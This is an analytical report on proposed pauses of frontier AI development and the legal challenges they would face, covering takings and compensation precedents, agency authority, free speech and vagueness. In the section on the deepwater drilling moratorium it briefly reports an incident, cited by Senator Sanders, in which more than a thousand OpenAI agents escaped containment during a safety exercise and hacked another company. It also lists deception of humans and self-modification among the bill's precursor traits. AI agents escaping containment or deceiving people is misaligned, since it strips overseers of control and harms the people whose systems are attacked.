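AI companies have usually attached their conditions to the start of a pause. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The company suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American, and said labs would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. It gave few other details.

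Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) raises a more specific suspicion, that Anthropic would keep earning billions of dollars from its existing models while its competitors stood still. The same could be said of any company with a good product, and it doesn't show that Anthropic is insincere. But a pause would hurt the leading companies less than those trying to catch up, much as a building moratorium takes nothing from people who own finished houses.

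Sanders has cited the companies' conditional support to argue for his own bills. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the data centre bill, they noted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had both said they would favour slowing down if other countries did too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But the bill would stop American construction whether or not anyone else stopped.

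In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is only loosely a pause proposal, because having those tools would not commit anyone to use them.

Some companies had earlier promised to pause voluntarily if their technology became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes a 2023 Anthropic commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and similar statements by Meta and OpenAI. The senator's office says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to honour these statements. Under such a promise, the company that would lose money from a pause also decides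 whether to start one. Casar said that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would reverse the order. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

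### A wait before each stronger model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that it will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

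Amodei wants to limit the speed of AI development. AI models increasingly help to build their successors, and he worries about a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. He proposes a law under which a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

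This pause starts again with every much stronger model, so it is neither fixed-term nor condition-based. It can end without officials finishing any rules. It is something like the time a planning office takes over each building application, except that it cannot overrun. Its weakness is that research can continue with the previous model throughout.

Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days. If its researchers must wait 60 days before using each new model, they spend the first half of each cycle on the old one. They lose half the benefit of the better model but no working days, and the loss is small if the old model is nearly as good.

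Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period with the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might advance. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. At the 60-day ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the delay per day of waiting fell from 2.6 days in the 14-day case to 2.1 in the 60-day case. These figures depend on a single model of something that has never happened, so the exact numbers don't mean much. It is easier to trust the reason for the small effect, which is that research continues during the wait.

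Gould and Bostock's estimate of the wait does not cover other parts of Amodei's outline that could slow development, including a government power to block risky training. A regulator who used that power often could impose a delay much longer than 90 days.

### The terms side by side

| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | When it ends | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately, if labs agree or governments act | After at least 6 months | Fixed-term, but only a minimum |
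| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date given | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Condition-based |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | On becoming law | When Congress passes the listed laws and expressly ends it | Condition-based |
| Anthropic's position, June 2026 | Frontier AI development | When several leading labs in several countries agree | Not established | Condition-based start |
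| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | At once | When a new department is staffed and has set rules | Condition-based |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | On becoming law | Never | Permanent ban |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model for AI research | Each time a company trains one | After 60 to 90 days | Recurring wait |
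| Anthropic's own rule, November 2026 | The same, at Anthropic only | Each new frontier model | After 14 days | Recurring wait |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Pretraining its next model | November 2026 | January 2027, after at least 6 weeks | Fixed-term |
| Lifland's proposal, December 2026 | AI research and development | As soon as possible | With an international slowdown deal, or if talks fail and China races | Condition-based |

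Only two pauses in the table have a fixed term: the one proposed in the 2023 letter and one that a company imposed on itself. None of the federal proposals resembles the usual local moratorium, which lapses unless the council votes to renew it.

### Why the sponsors prefer conditions

Sanders and Casar have said little about why their pause should not have an end date, but their reasons for pausing suggest an answer. Sanders says the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, and he argues that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Casar complains that AI "is less regulated than the average food truck". If the danger comes from a lack of oversight, a one-year pause that expires without new rules would not remove it.

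Lifland has a different reason. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Any end date chosen today would therefore be a guess.

Opponents have mostly objected to the scale of the bills or to the United States acting alone. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The lack of an end date has drawn less attention, though the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* described the data centre moratorium as "of unspecified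 length". Opponents could also cite the history of water and nuclear moratoria, which can last for decades.

Sanders and Casar respond to the international objection by proposing to make a worldwide ban on superintelligence official American policy and pursue it through agreements and export controls. But the pause in their summary does not depend on those efforts succeeding. If China refused to sign an agreement and kept training larger models, American companies would still have to wait for the department and its rules. Lifland wants a pause sooner than almost anyone, but would let American companies resume in that situation.

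## Would owners be owed compensation for an AI pause?

Most owners probably would not be owed compensation. Most pause proposals would restrict what companies do with their property without seizing it, and courts seldom order payment for such restrictions. Developers with half-built data centres and chips they could neither install nor easily sell would have the strongest claims. Compensation would be much more likely if a law made companies hand over their chips or publish their trade secrets.

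### The wartime order that closed the gold mines

The closest precedent is probably the federal order that shut American gold mines during the Second World War. In 1941 the country was short of copper and the machinery to mine it, so officials gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. Copper mines were also losing skilled workers to the army and to better-paid jobs. Some officials at the War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, argued that closing the gold mines would lead their miners to take jobs in copper mines.

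The evidence for this was weak, as McKinney (2018) recounts in *Order L-208*. Board reports suggested that closures would free 4,000 to 5,000 gold miners. Wilbur Nelson, who headed the board's mining branch, expected them to take jobs in shipyards and aircraft factories instead. On 1 October 1942, after five hours of argument with mine owners, the staff cut their estimate to 3,270 men, only 600 of whom were miners and muckers with the skills copper mines needed. Nelson said a new draft would give the mines six months to close. The next day the War Department demanded immediate closure, and the board soon gave in.

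The order of 8 October gave mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. Small mines were exempt, and owners could appeal on grounds of hardship. The order lasted almost 33 months, about as long as the Tahoe freeze.

Closing the gold mines did little for copper production. McKinney estimates that perhaps 100 gold miners moved to strategic metal mines and stayed for more than a year. The board's own evaluation found the benefits "small in proportion to the economic distress and individual hardship". The Idaho Maryland mine in California spent $75,000 a month on upkeep while swelling rock crushed its timbers. The mine never made a profit again, though McKinney mainly blames the price of gold, which stayed at $35 an ounce after the war while costs rose.

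The first owner to sue, in 1950, lost. But in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the U.S. Court of Claims decided that the order was arbitrary and that six companies deserved compensation. It dismissed three other claims because those companies had not shown that they could have kept mining without the order.

The Supreme Court reversed the award in 1958. Justice Burton's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) stressed that the government had not occupied the mines or used their equipment. He accepted that officials had mainly wanted the miners' labor, but noted that the order left the miners free to choose their next job. Fewer chose copper than officials had hoped, but Burton thought this didn't matter because officials had considered the question carefully and acted for proper reasons. He concluded that the owners' losses were "incidental to the Government's lawful regulation"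 of matters it reasonably thought essential to the war.

Two justices dissented, but only Justice Harlan would have found a taking. He argued that the government wanted only for the mines to stand idle and release their workers, so it would have gained nothing more by seizing them. He did not think compensation should depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag" at the mine.

The decision would help a government defend an AI pause against compensation claims. Congress would be stopping part of an industry for a time without taking over its property, and Burton's reasoning suggests that the government would not owe money merely because the pause achieved little. The government could also argue that AI development is dangerous to the public, which nobody had claimed about gold mining in 1942. But the country was then at war, and even Harlan agreed that courts should hesitate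 to award compensation for wartime rules that affect everyone to some degree. A peacetime AI pause would put much of its cost on a few companies and their investors.

Owners have done better against at least one peacetime restriction. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States*, developers had built low-income housing with federally insured 40-year mortgages. They had the right to repay the loans after 20 years and then charge market rents, but Congress restricted early repayment for several years because it feared losing cheap housing. In 2003 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in claims of this kind, applied the Penn Central test and found a temporary taking. In 2007 it set aside a later award in the same litigation and told the trial court to compare the owners' losses with the value of the whole property, not just with the income from the restricted years.

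The 2007 ruling makes the housing cases more like Tahoe. The developers' best argument was that their mortgages and federal regulations had expressly given them a right to repay early. AI companies would also lack that argument, because no comparable promise gives them a right to train a more capable model.

### Restricting goods and seizing them

The Fifth Amendment protects movable goods, such as chips, as well as land, but courts distinguish sharply between restricting the use of goods and taking them away. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle artefacts, including those lawfully obtained before the ban. Owners could still keep and transport them. The Court described the right to sell as one strand in a bundle of property rights and held that losing one strand was not a taking. A ban on exporting AI chips would probably survive a takings challenge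 for the same reason.

Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, had a much stronger case. Under a federal programme to steady raisin prices, growers had to hand over part of their crop without payment, 47 per cent one year and 30 per cent the next. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that taking the raisins was a categorical taking, as taking a car or a house would be.

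The Hornes accepted that the government could have banned the sale of the same raisins without automatically owing them anything. The Court admitted that a ban and a seizure might cost a grower the same amount, but it held that the means matter under the Constitution as well as the result. A law that made AI companies give 30 per cent of their chips to a public safety laboratory would resemble the raisin programme, but a pause that left the chips with their owners would not.

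### Model weights and trade secrets

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. If a company keeps them secret, they are probably a trade secret, which the law defines broadly as business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Publishing the weights ends any trade secret protection for them.

The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency disclose much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can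 keep others from having it, so disclosure destroys that value even if the owner can still use the information.

By that reasoning, a pause on training takes very little from a trade secret, because the company still has weights that its competitors lack. A law that required companies to publish their weights or share them with rivals would take more, because competitors would then have them too.

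Monsanto's rights depended on when it had submitted its data. Before October 1972, pesticide law gave applicants no assurance of confidentiality. From then until September 1978, it guaranteed that the agency would not disclose anything that qualified as a trade secret. After that, the law specified in advance how the agency could use and disclose applicants' data. The Court held that only data submitted in the middle period could support a takings claim. Under the superintelligence bill, companies would have to give a new federal department their plans before starting development. They could hardly claim compensation if the department later used those plans in ways the law had already specified.

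*Horne* limits this argument. The government argued that the raisin growers, like Monsanto, had accepted its terms in return for access to a market. The Court replied that selling raisins is an ordinary use of one's own property, not a special benefit like a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. A court would have to decide whether training an advanced AI model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides. AI companies' own warnings about the dangers of their technology would make the comparison to pesticides easier.

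### What investors could expect

Those warnings also bear on investors' expectations, one of the three factors in the Penn Central test. Blackmun wrote that the pesticide industry had long attracted "great public concern and significant government regulation", so Monsanto should have known, even before 1972, that the government might one day disclose its data.

Government lawyers would say the same about AI, and they would have plenty of evidence in the findings of Senator Sanders's data centre bill. Elon Musk asked in 2018 why there was no regulatory oversight of a technology he considered more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the world needed an effective regulatory framework. Someone who invested after reading these statements could not be very surprised by new rules.

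But Congress had regulated pesticides since 1910, whereas AI has had years of public concern without much federal regulation. A company suing over Representative Casar's bill could cite his complaint that AI is less regulated than a food truck. An investor could also have expected safety tests and reporting rules without expecting a complete stop. Similarly, Justice O'Connor's partial dissent in *Monsanto* saw no reason why heavy regulation should have made it unreasonable for a company to expect the government to keep its secrets, particularly when a criminal statute barred officials from disclosing them.

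The companies have the better argument for compensation for money they spent before anyone in Congress proposed a pause. Their argument is weaker for projects they began after March 2026, when Sanders introduced his bill, though most bills fail and a court might not expect investors to plan around one. If Congress passed a pause with a delayed start, anyone who began building after it passed but before it took effect would have a very weak claim.

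### A stop on new training runs

Suppose Congress stopped companies from training more capable models but let them keep selling the models they had. This is roughly what the 2023 open letter asked for and what the superintelligence bill would do for a time.

The economic impact of a pause would be reduced because chips used for training can also run existing models for customers. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for each purpose. If it switched the training chips to running models for customers and they earned half as much as before, its income from all its chips would fall by a quarter. Over a 32-month pause, the company would lose about 13 per cent of what the chips could earn in a five-year life. Its existing models might also sell for longer, since no competitor could release a much better one.

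The other two factors would probably also favour the government, as the trial judge found they did at Tahoe, so the company would very likely lose. Like the Tahoe moratorium, an AI pause would be a general rule to protect the public and would not seize property.

A start-up with no model to sell would suffer more, but it would have to identify the property it had lost, and hopes of future profit would not be enough. Valid contracts count as property, so a start-up might cite a two-year lease on computing capacity, unless it could rent that capacity to someone else. It would also have to show that it could have trained its model if there had been no pause. Three of the gold companies failed to show the equivalent for their mines.

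### Why a chip is different from land

Justice Stevens argued in the Tahoe case that land recovers its value when a ban ends. But idle chips lose value because newer and faster ones keep arriving. If a chip is useful for five years and each year of use is worth the same, 32 idle months cost its owner 32/60 of its value, or 53 per cent. The table compares this with land, using the 8 per cent discount rate from the earlier example.

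| Length of the pause | Loss on land | Loss on an idle chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 20% |
| 32 months | 19% | 53% |
| 5 years | 32% | 100% |

The first years of a chip's life are probably worth more than the last. If each year of use were worth 30 per cent less than the one before, a new chip that stood idle for 32 months would lose about 73 per cent of its value.

A temporary ban could therefore make a chip worthless, although Justice Stevens thought it could not make land worthless. Judge Reinhardt had doubted that anyone would design a moratorium long enough to remove all of a property's present value, but a five-year ban could do that to chips even if Congress didn't intend it.

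The owner of a chip made worthless by a pause might not receive automatic compensation. *Lucas* requires compensation when a rule removes all economic use, but that case was about land. In *Horne*, the Court repeated a remark from *Lucas* that owners of movable goods may expect new regulation to make those goods economically worthless. The chip's owner might therefore have to rely on the *Penn Central* test.

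The 53 per cent figure also rests on the assumption that a chip loses value at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If chips mainly wore out through use, an idle one would keep more of its value. A worldwide pause might also reduce demand for faster chips, so old ones would go out of date more slowly.

More importantly, few of the proposals would idle chips that are already running. The data centre bill would stop construction and upgrades but let existing sites keep operating. Chips in those sites might even become more valuable, because nobody could add to the supply. Amodei's proposed wait would not stop any chips either, since companies could keep using their previous models for research.

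The exception is chips bought for a data centre that is still under construction. The data centre bill would bar the developer from installing them. The developer would also find few buyers, because owners of existing AI data centres could not buy the chips for upgrades and the bill's export ban would rule out most sales abroad.

### A half-built data centre

Suppose a developer has spent $600 million on land and buildings and $400 million on new chips when the bill becomes law, and the moratorium lasts 32 months. At the rates in the table, the land and buildings lose about $111 million and the chips about $213 million. The total of $324 million is just under a third of the investment. If the moratorium lasted six years, the chips would be worthless and the total loss would be about $622 million.

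Those are large losses, but courts have upheld zoning laws that cost owners 75 per cent of their property's value. The developer might also be able to reduce its losses by installing less powerful, air-cooled equipment and finishing the building as an ordinary data centre, which the bill would allow. If that were practical, the site would still have an economic use and *Lucas* would not apply.

The developer's expectations would be stronger than the AI company's in the previous example, especially if the developer had permits and was building in reliance on them. A vested right under state law could not stop Congress from halting the work, but it would be good evidence that the developer had reasonably expected to finish. The government would answer that the moratorium applied to the whole industry and that nobody had occupied the site.

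The lack of an end date would help the developer, because uncertainty could make the loss much greater than a third. Courts also look at what the government does during the delay. *Moratoria as Categorical Regulatory Takings* (Roberts, 2001) describes a town that banned new sewer connections until it had "rectified" its sewer problems and then did nothing about them. The court found a taking. If Congress stopped construction until it passed new laws and then did not try to pass any, developers would cite that case.

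This developer would have a serious claim, which would grow stronger each year that Congress did nothing. After only 32 months, though, the government would still be more likely to win.

### Suing for money

Even if the developer won, the pause would ordinarily continue, because a regulation that takes property is not void but carries what Roberts calls "a price tag". The government can keep the restriction and pay for a permanent taking, or lift it and pay for the time it was in force.

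Owners sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, the successor to the court that heard the gold cases. The Tucker Act lets that court hear claims based on the Constitution. In *Monsanto*, a trial judge barred the EPA from using or disclosing the company's data. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because a court should not block an authorised taking for public use when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

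The pesticide law offered no payment for disclosure to the public, but the Court did not read that omission as barring claims for compensation. Sanders's data centre bill doesn't mention compensation either, so owners could presumably still sue for it. If Congress expressly barred such claims, owners would have a better argument for stopping the pause itself.

An AI company could also raise a takings claim as a defence. In *Horne*, the Court let the Hornes do this against their fine, without first paying it and suing for the money. But the company would have to break the law first, and few executives would try that under the superintelligence bill, where the penalty could be up to 20 years in prison.

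A successful claim could take more than a decade. The gold mine owners received their final ruling 13 years after the order ended, and the Tahoe owners waited 14 years just for a trial. Many AI companies could not wait that long for money. Congress can choose to pay people whom a court would not compensate, but the gold mine owners' supporters introduced compensation bills from 1945 onwards and none passed. In 1952 Congress only gave the owners another year to sue.

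The government estimated that losing the gold cases would cost it $30 million to $60 million. Compensation for an AI pause could cost far more. If each of the roughly 700 large data centres under construction in May 2026 had a claim for the $324 million in the example, the total would be about $227 billion. The total could be much lower, because the example is invented and many of the claims would fail. But the risk of owing that much would give Congress a strong reason to exempt projects already under way.

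Congress could also reduce what the government owes by helping owners recover part of their losses from someone else. The pesticide law did this by requiring companies that relied on Monsanto's data to offer it payment, with arbitration if the two sides could not agree. The Court held that the government would owe nothing for that use if arbitration fully covered Monsanto's loss. At Tahoe, the 1987 plan let people who could not build on their own land sell development rights for use elsewhere in the area. Lazarus (2003) reports in *Celebrating Tahoe-Sierra* that these rights could sell for significant sums. An AI pause could similarly let a developer whose project it stopped sell a right to build once construction resumes.

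## What other legal challenges would an AI pause face?

Courts would probably strike down an AI pause that the president or a federal agency ordered without clear permission from Congress. A pause that Congress enacted would be much harder to defeat, though developers could still argue that it restricted free speech or was too vague to obey. These challenges could end a pause, whereas a successful claim for compensation normally leaves it in force.

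### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted almost three months. The president gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 already in progress. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels supplied the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies.

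A federal statute let the Interior Department suspend drilling that threatened serious harm to life, property or the environment. But federal agencies must explain how the facts led to their decisions, and under the Administrative Procedure Act a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana decided on 22 June 2010 that the companies challenging the drilling moratorium would probably win on that ground, and he blocked the moratorium while the case continued.

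Feldman could not see how the department's findings led to such a broad ban, and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" The department's report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the ban started at 500 feet. The department had not estimated how long the new safety measures would take, or analysed the risk from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered stopping each rig only until it met the new rules. The report implied that seven outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but the blanket ban was added after their review, and five of them publicly disagreed with it.

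Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. Six days later one of his officials told drilling companies that a second moratorium was coming, so they had little reason to pay to restart. On 12 July he replaced the first moratorium with one that was the same "in scope and substance" but backed by fuller reasons and more evidence (Southwick, 2013, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*). He lifted it on 12 October, a few weeks early. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs, but the appeals court reversed him because his injunction had not forbidden a new moratorium.

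The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit never decided whether the first moratorium was lawful. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), two judges dismissed the government's appeal as moot because Salazar had withdrawn the order. Judge Dennis dissented, partly because the same dispute could recur and escape review again. New York judges had accepted a similar argument when Pine Plains kept replacing its expired moratoria.

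The injunction was in force for only 20 days before the second moratorium replaced the first, and the two moratoria together lasted about four and a half months. An agency that paused AI training could probably recover from a similar defeat by writing a better explanation, if it had the evidence to support one. When Senator Sanders announced his superintelligence ban, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An agency that stopped every developer because of that incident would need evidence about the other companies' models too.

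### The eviction moratorium

An agency's explanation makes no difference if the agency never had the power to act. In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from rental homes with certain kinds of federal support. Congress did not renew the ban when it expired in July, so the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own. The CDC's ban covered all rental homes in the country and carried criminal penalties. Congress extended it by a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times on its own, through July 2021.

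A trial judge ruled for the landlords in May 2021 but suspended the ruling during the government's appeal. The Supreme Court at first left the CDC's eviction moratorium in place. Justice Kavanaugh thought it was unlawful but voted to let it continue because it would end within weeks. Three days after it expired, the CDC imposed a nearly identical one in counties where COVID-19 was spreading quickly. The Court ended the new moratorium on 26 August, with three justices dissenting, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

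The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules it considers necessary to stop disease spreading between states. The law's examples include fumigation and pest extermination, and the majority thought stopping evictions was too far removed from these. Even if the law were ambiguous, the majority wrote, Congress must "speak clearly" when it gives an agency power over matters of vast economic and political significance. The moratorium protected between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in emergency rental assistance.

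Lawyers call this rule the major questions doctrine. What counts as a major question is "somewhat in the eyes of the beholder", according to Legal Planet's *another worrisome signal from the supreme court* (2021). Even so, almost any judge would probably consider a national halt to AI development a major question. Justice Breyer pointed out in dissent that the 1944 law also allows "other measures", and that nobody disputed the CDC's power to impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more. His reading is reasonable, but an agency planning an AI pause has to expect courts to follow the majority's.

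### A pause by presidential order

A president could not get around this problem by declaring an emergency and acting alone. The majority in the eviction case cited *Youngstown*, the 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the government believed the seizure "was necessary to avert a national catastrophe".

A president would therefore need an existing statute, and *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) doubts that one exists. The Defense Production Act gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. But Rinehart found no clear provision for stopping a company from building an AI system in the United States. A president might try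 to do this indirectly by giving military projects first claim on AI chips, much as wartime officials put gold mines last in line for equipment. Chip companies and AI developers would argue that Congress passed the act to promote production.

Rinehart also found no clear basis in emergency powers for a pause. He notes that restrictions called the Berman Amendments would make it hard for a president to shut down computer programs or communication services. He concludes that Congress would probably have to write new law.

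Congress could solve most of these problems by enacting the pause itself. It has broad power over interstate commerce, and training a model to sell across the country is plainly commercial. Sanders's data centre bill would clearly authorise a moratorium, since its official title in the U.S. Senate copy begins "To impose a moratorium". The Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, not Congress, so a judge could not strike down the bill's 20-megawatt threshold just because Congress had failed to explain it, as Feldman did with the 500-foot line. But if Congress left an agency to choose the threshold or decide when the pause ended, companies could challenge those decisions the way Hornbeck did.

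A narrower law could lead to a dispute like the one over evictions. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it passed and officials used it to stop all frontier training, companies would argue that Congress had authorised officials to judge one model at a time and had said nothing about pausing an industry. If Congress wants an agency to be able to order a general pause, it should write that into the statute.

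### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment limits Congress as well as agencies, so developers could use it to challenge any pause. It protects people's right to receive information, including over the internet. In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published soon after the 2023 open letter, John Villasenor sees "a good (though untested) argument" that a company that has collected a large dataset without breaching copyright or a contract also has a right to train a model on that data.

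Rinehart supports this with two cases from the 1990s disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export controls on encryption software, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit accepted that source code is a form of speech. That opinion is a weak precedent because the court later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put his encryption programs on his website. A trial judge thought encryption software was not expressive enough to deserve protection, but the Sixth Circuit disagreed because programmers use source code to exchange ideas.

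Both men wanted to publish code that other people could read. A pause on training would instead stop companies from running very large computations, which produce sets of numbers that hardly anyone could read as an expression of ideas. People could still publish code, papers and opinions about AI. The government would therefore argue that a pause regulates conduct. Courts give the government much more freedom when a law targets conduct and affects speech only incidentally. For example, a building moratorium can delay a bookshop as well as a warehouse without restricting books.

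Developers would reply that governments can suppress speech by restricting what speakers need. A limit on how much ink a newspaper could buy would regulate purchases, but it would obviously affect speech too. Many people now use AI models to write, and a better model might help them write better. This is a serious reply, but newspapers use ink only to print, whereas people also use AI models to write software, run machines and break into computers. A pause would also let everyone keep writing with existing models.

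The government would probably win this argument if the pause applied to every model above a certain amount of computation, regardless of the data used to train it or what it wrote, as the superintelligence bill's 10^25-operation threshold does. The government's case would be weaker if the law singled out models for the content of their output, and weakest if it stopped researchers from publishing training code, which is close to what Junger wanted to do. The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software is speech when Rinehart wrote, so these predictions are uncertain.

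### Would developers know what the law forbids?

Courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it leaves officials free to decide whom to prosecute. The superintelligence bill could face this challenge because it carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare that penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognise than superintelligence.

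Their main definition of superintelligence depends on whether a system can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Suppose a company tests its model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 80 but specialists at only 30. The definition does not specify whether to compare the model with average adults or specialists, or whether 30 tasks are a broad range. It also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so the company would have to predict what other people might do with its model.

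The bill goes further than the summary. Del Schlangen quotes its text in the libertarian magazine Reason (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call, the list also includes a system's ability to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

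METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating it. Automating research is a clearer test, but the sponsors said in September that today's models already "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, companies would break the law by keeping their existing models, and the separate pause on advanced development would hardly matter. The sponsors may not intend this, since their summary also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

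Vagueness challenges often fail when the law clearly covers the person making them. A company whose model outperformed specialists at nearly everything would have little success arguing that the law is unclear in borderline cases. Courts are also more likely to uphold a criminal law against a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew they were doing something forbidden. But Reason notes that this bill would also punish reckless violations, so a researcher who suspected that a model might qualify and continued anyway could be at risk.

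Congress could fix most of this by naming tests and pass marks, or by giving the department a deadline to publish them and delaying the criminal penalties until they are published. The computing threshold for the pause is much clearer, because a company can estimate a training run's size before it starts. Casar also wants a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The September bill uses that term once without defining it, so a bill on it would need a definition.

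### Could a state act alone?

States do not need permission from Congress to regulate for health and safety, and New York has already paused permits for its largest data centres. A state could likewise try to pause AI training within its borders. Companies would probably move the work to another state, and if the first state tried to apply its law there, they could argue that it was interfering with interstate commerce.

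Congress could also override such a law, because valid federal laws prevail over state ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, Stan reported.

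A state pause on training would clearly target the development of AI models. A data centre moratorium based on water or electricity use might not, since it would apply whatever the computers were doing. California's nuclear moratorium survived similarly because the Supreme Court accepted that the state's reasons were economic. A legislature that wanted to slow AI would therefore have a reason to cite electricity bills instead, and judges would have to decide whether to accept that as its real motive.

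### Which challenges are most likely to succeed?

The challenges are in order of how likely each is to stop the kind of pause it applies to.

| Challenge | Pause at risk | Likelihood of success | Could better drafting fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority from Congress | One that the president or an agency orders | Very high | Only a new statute could |
| Federal override | A state pause on training | High if Congress passes either draft | No, though a state could pause data centres instead |
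| Poor explanation | One that an agency orders under a valid statute | Moderate, but perhaps only for weeks | Yes, with evidence and reasons for each limit |
| Vagueness | The criminal ban on superintelligence | Moderate for the ban, low for the pause | Yes, with measurable definitions |
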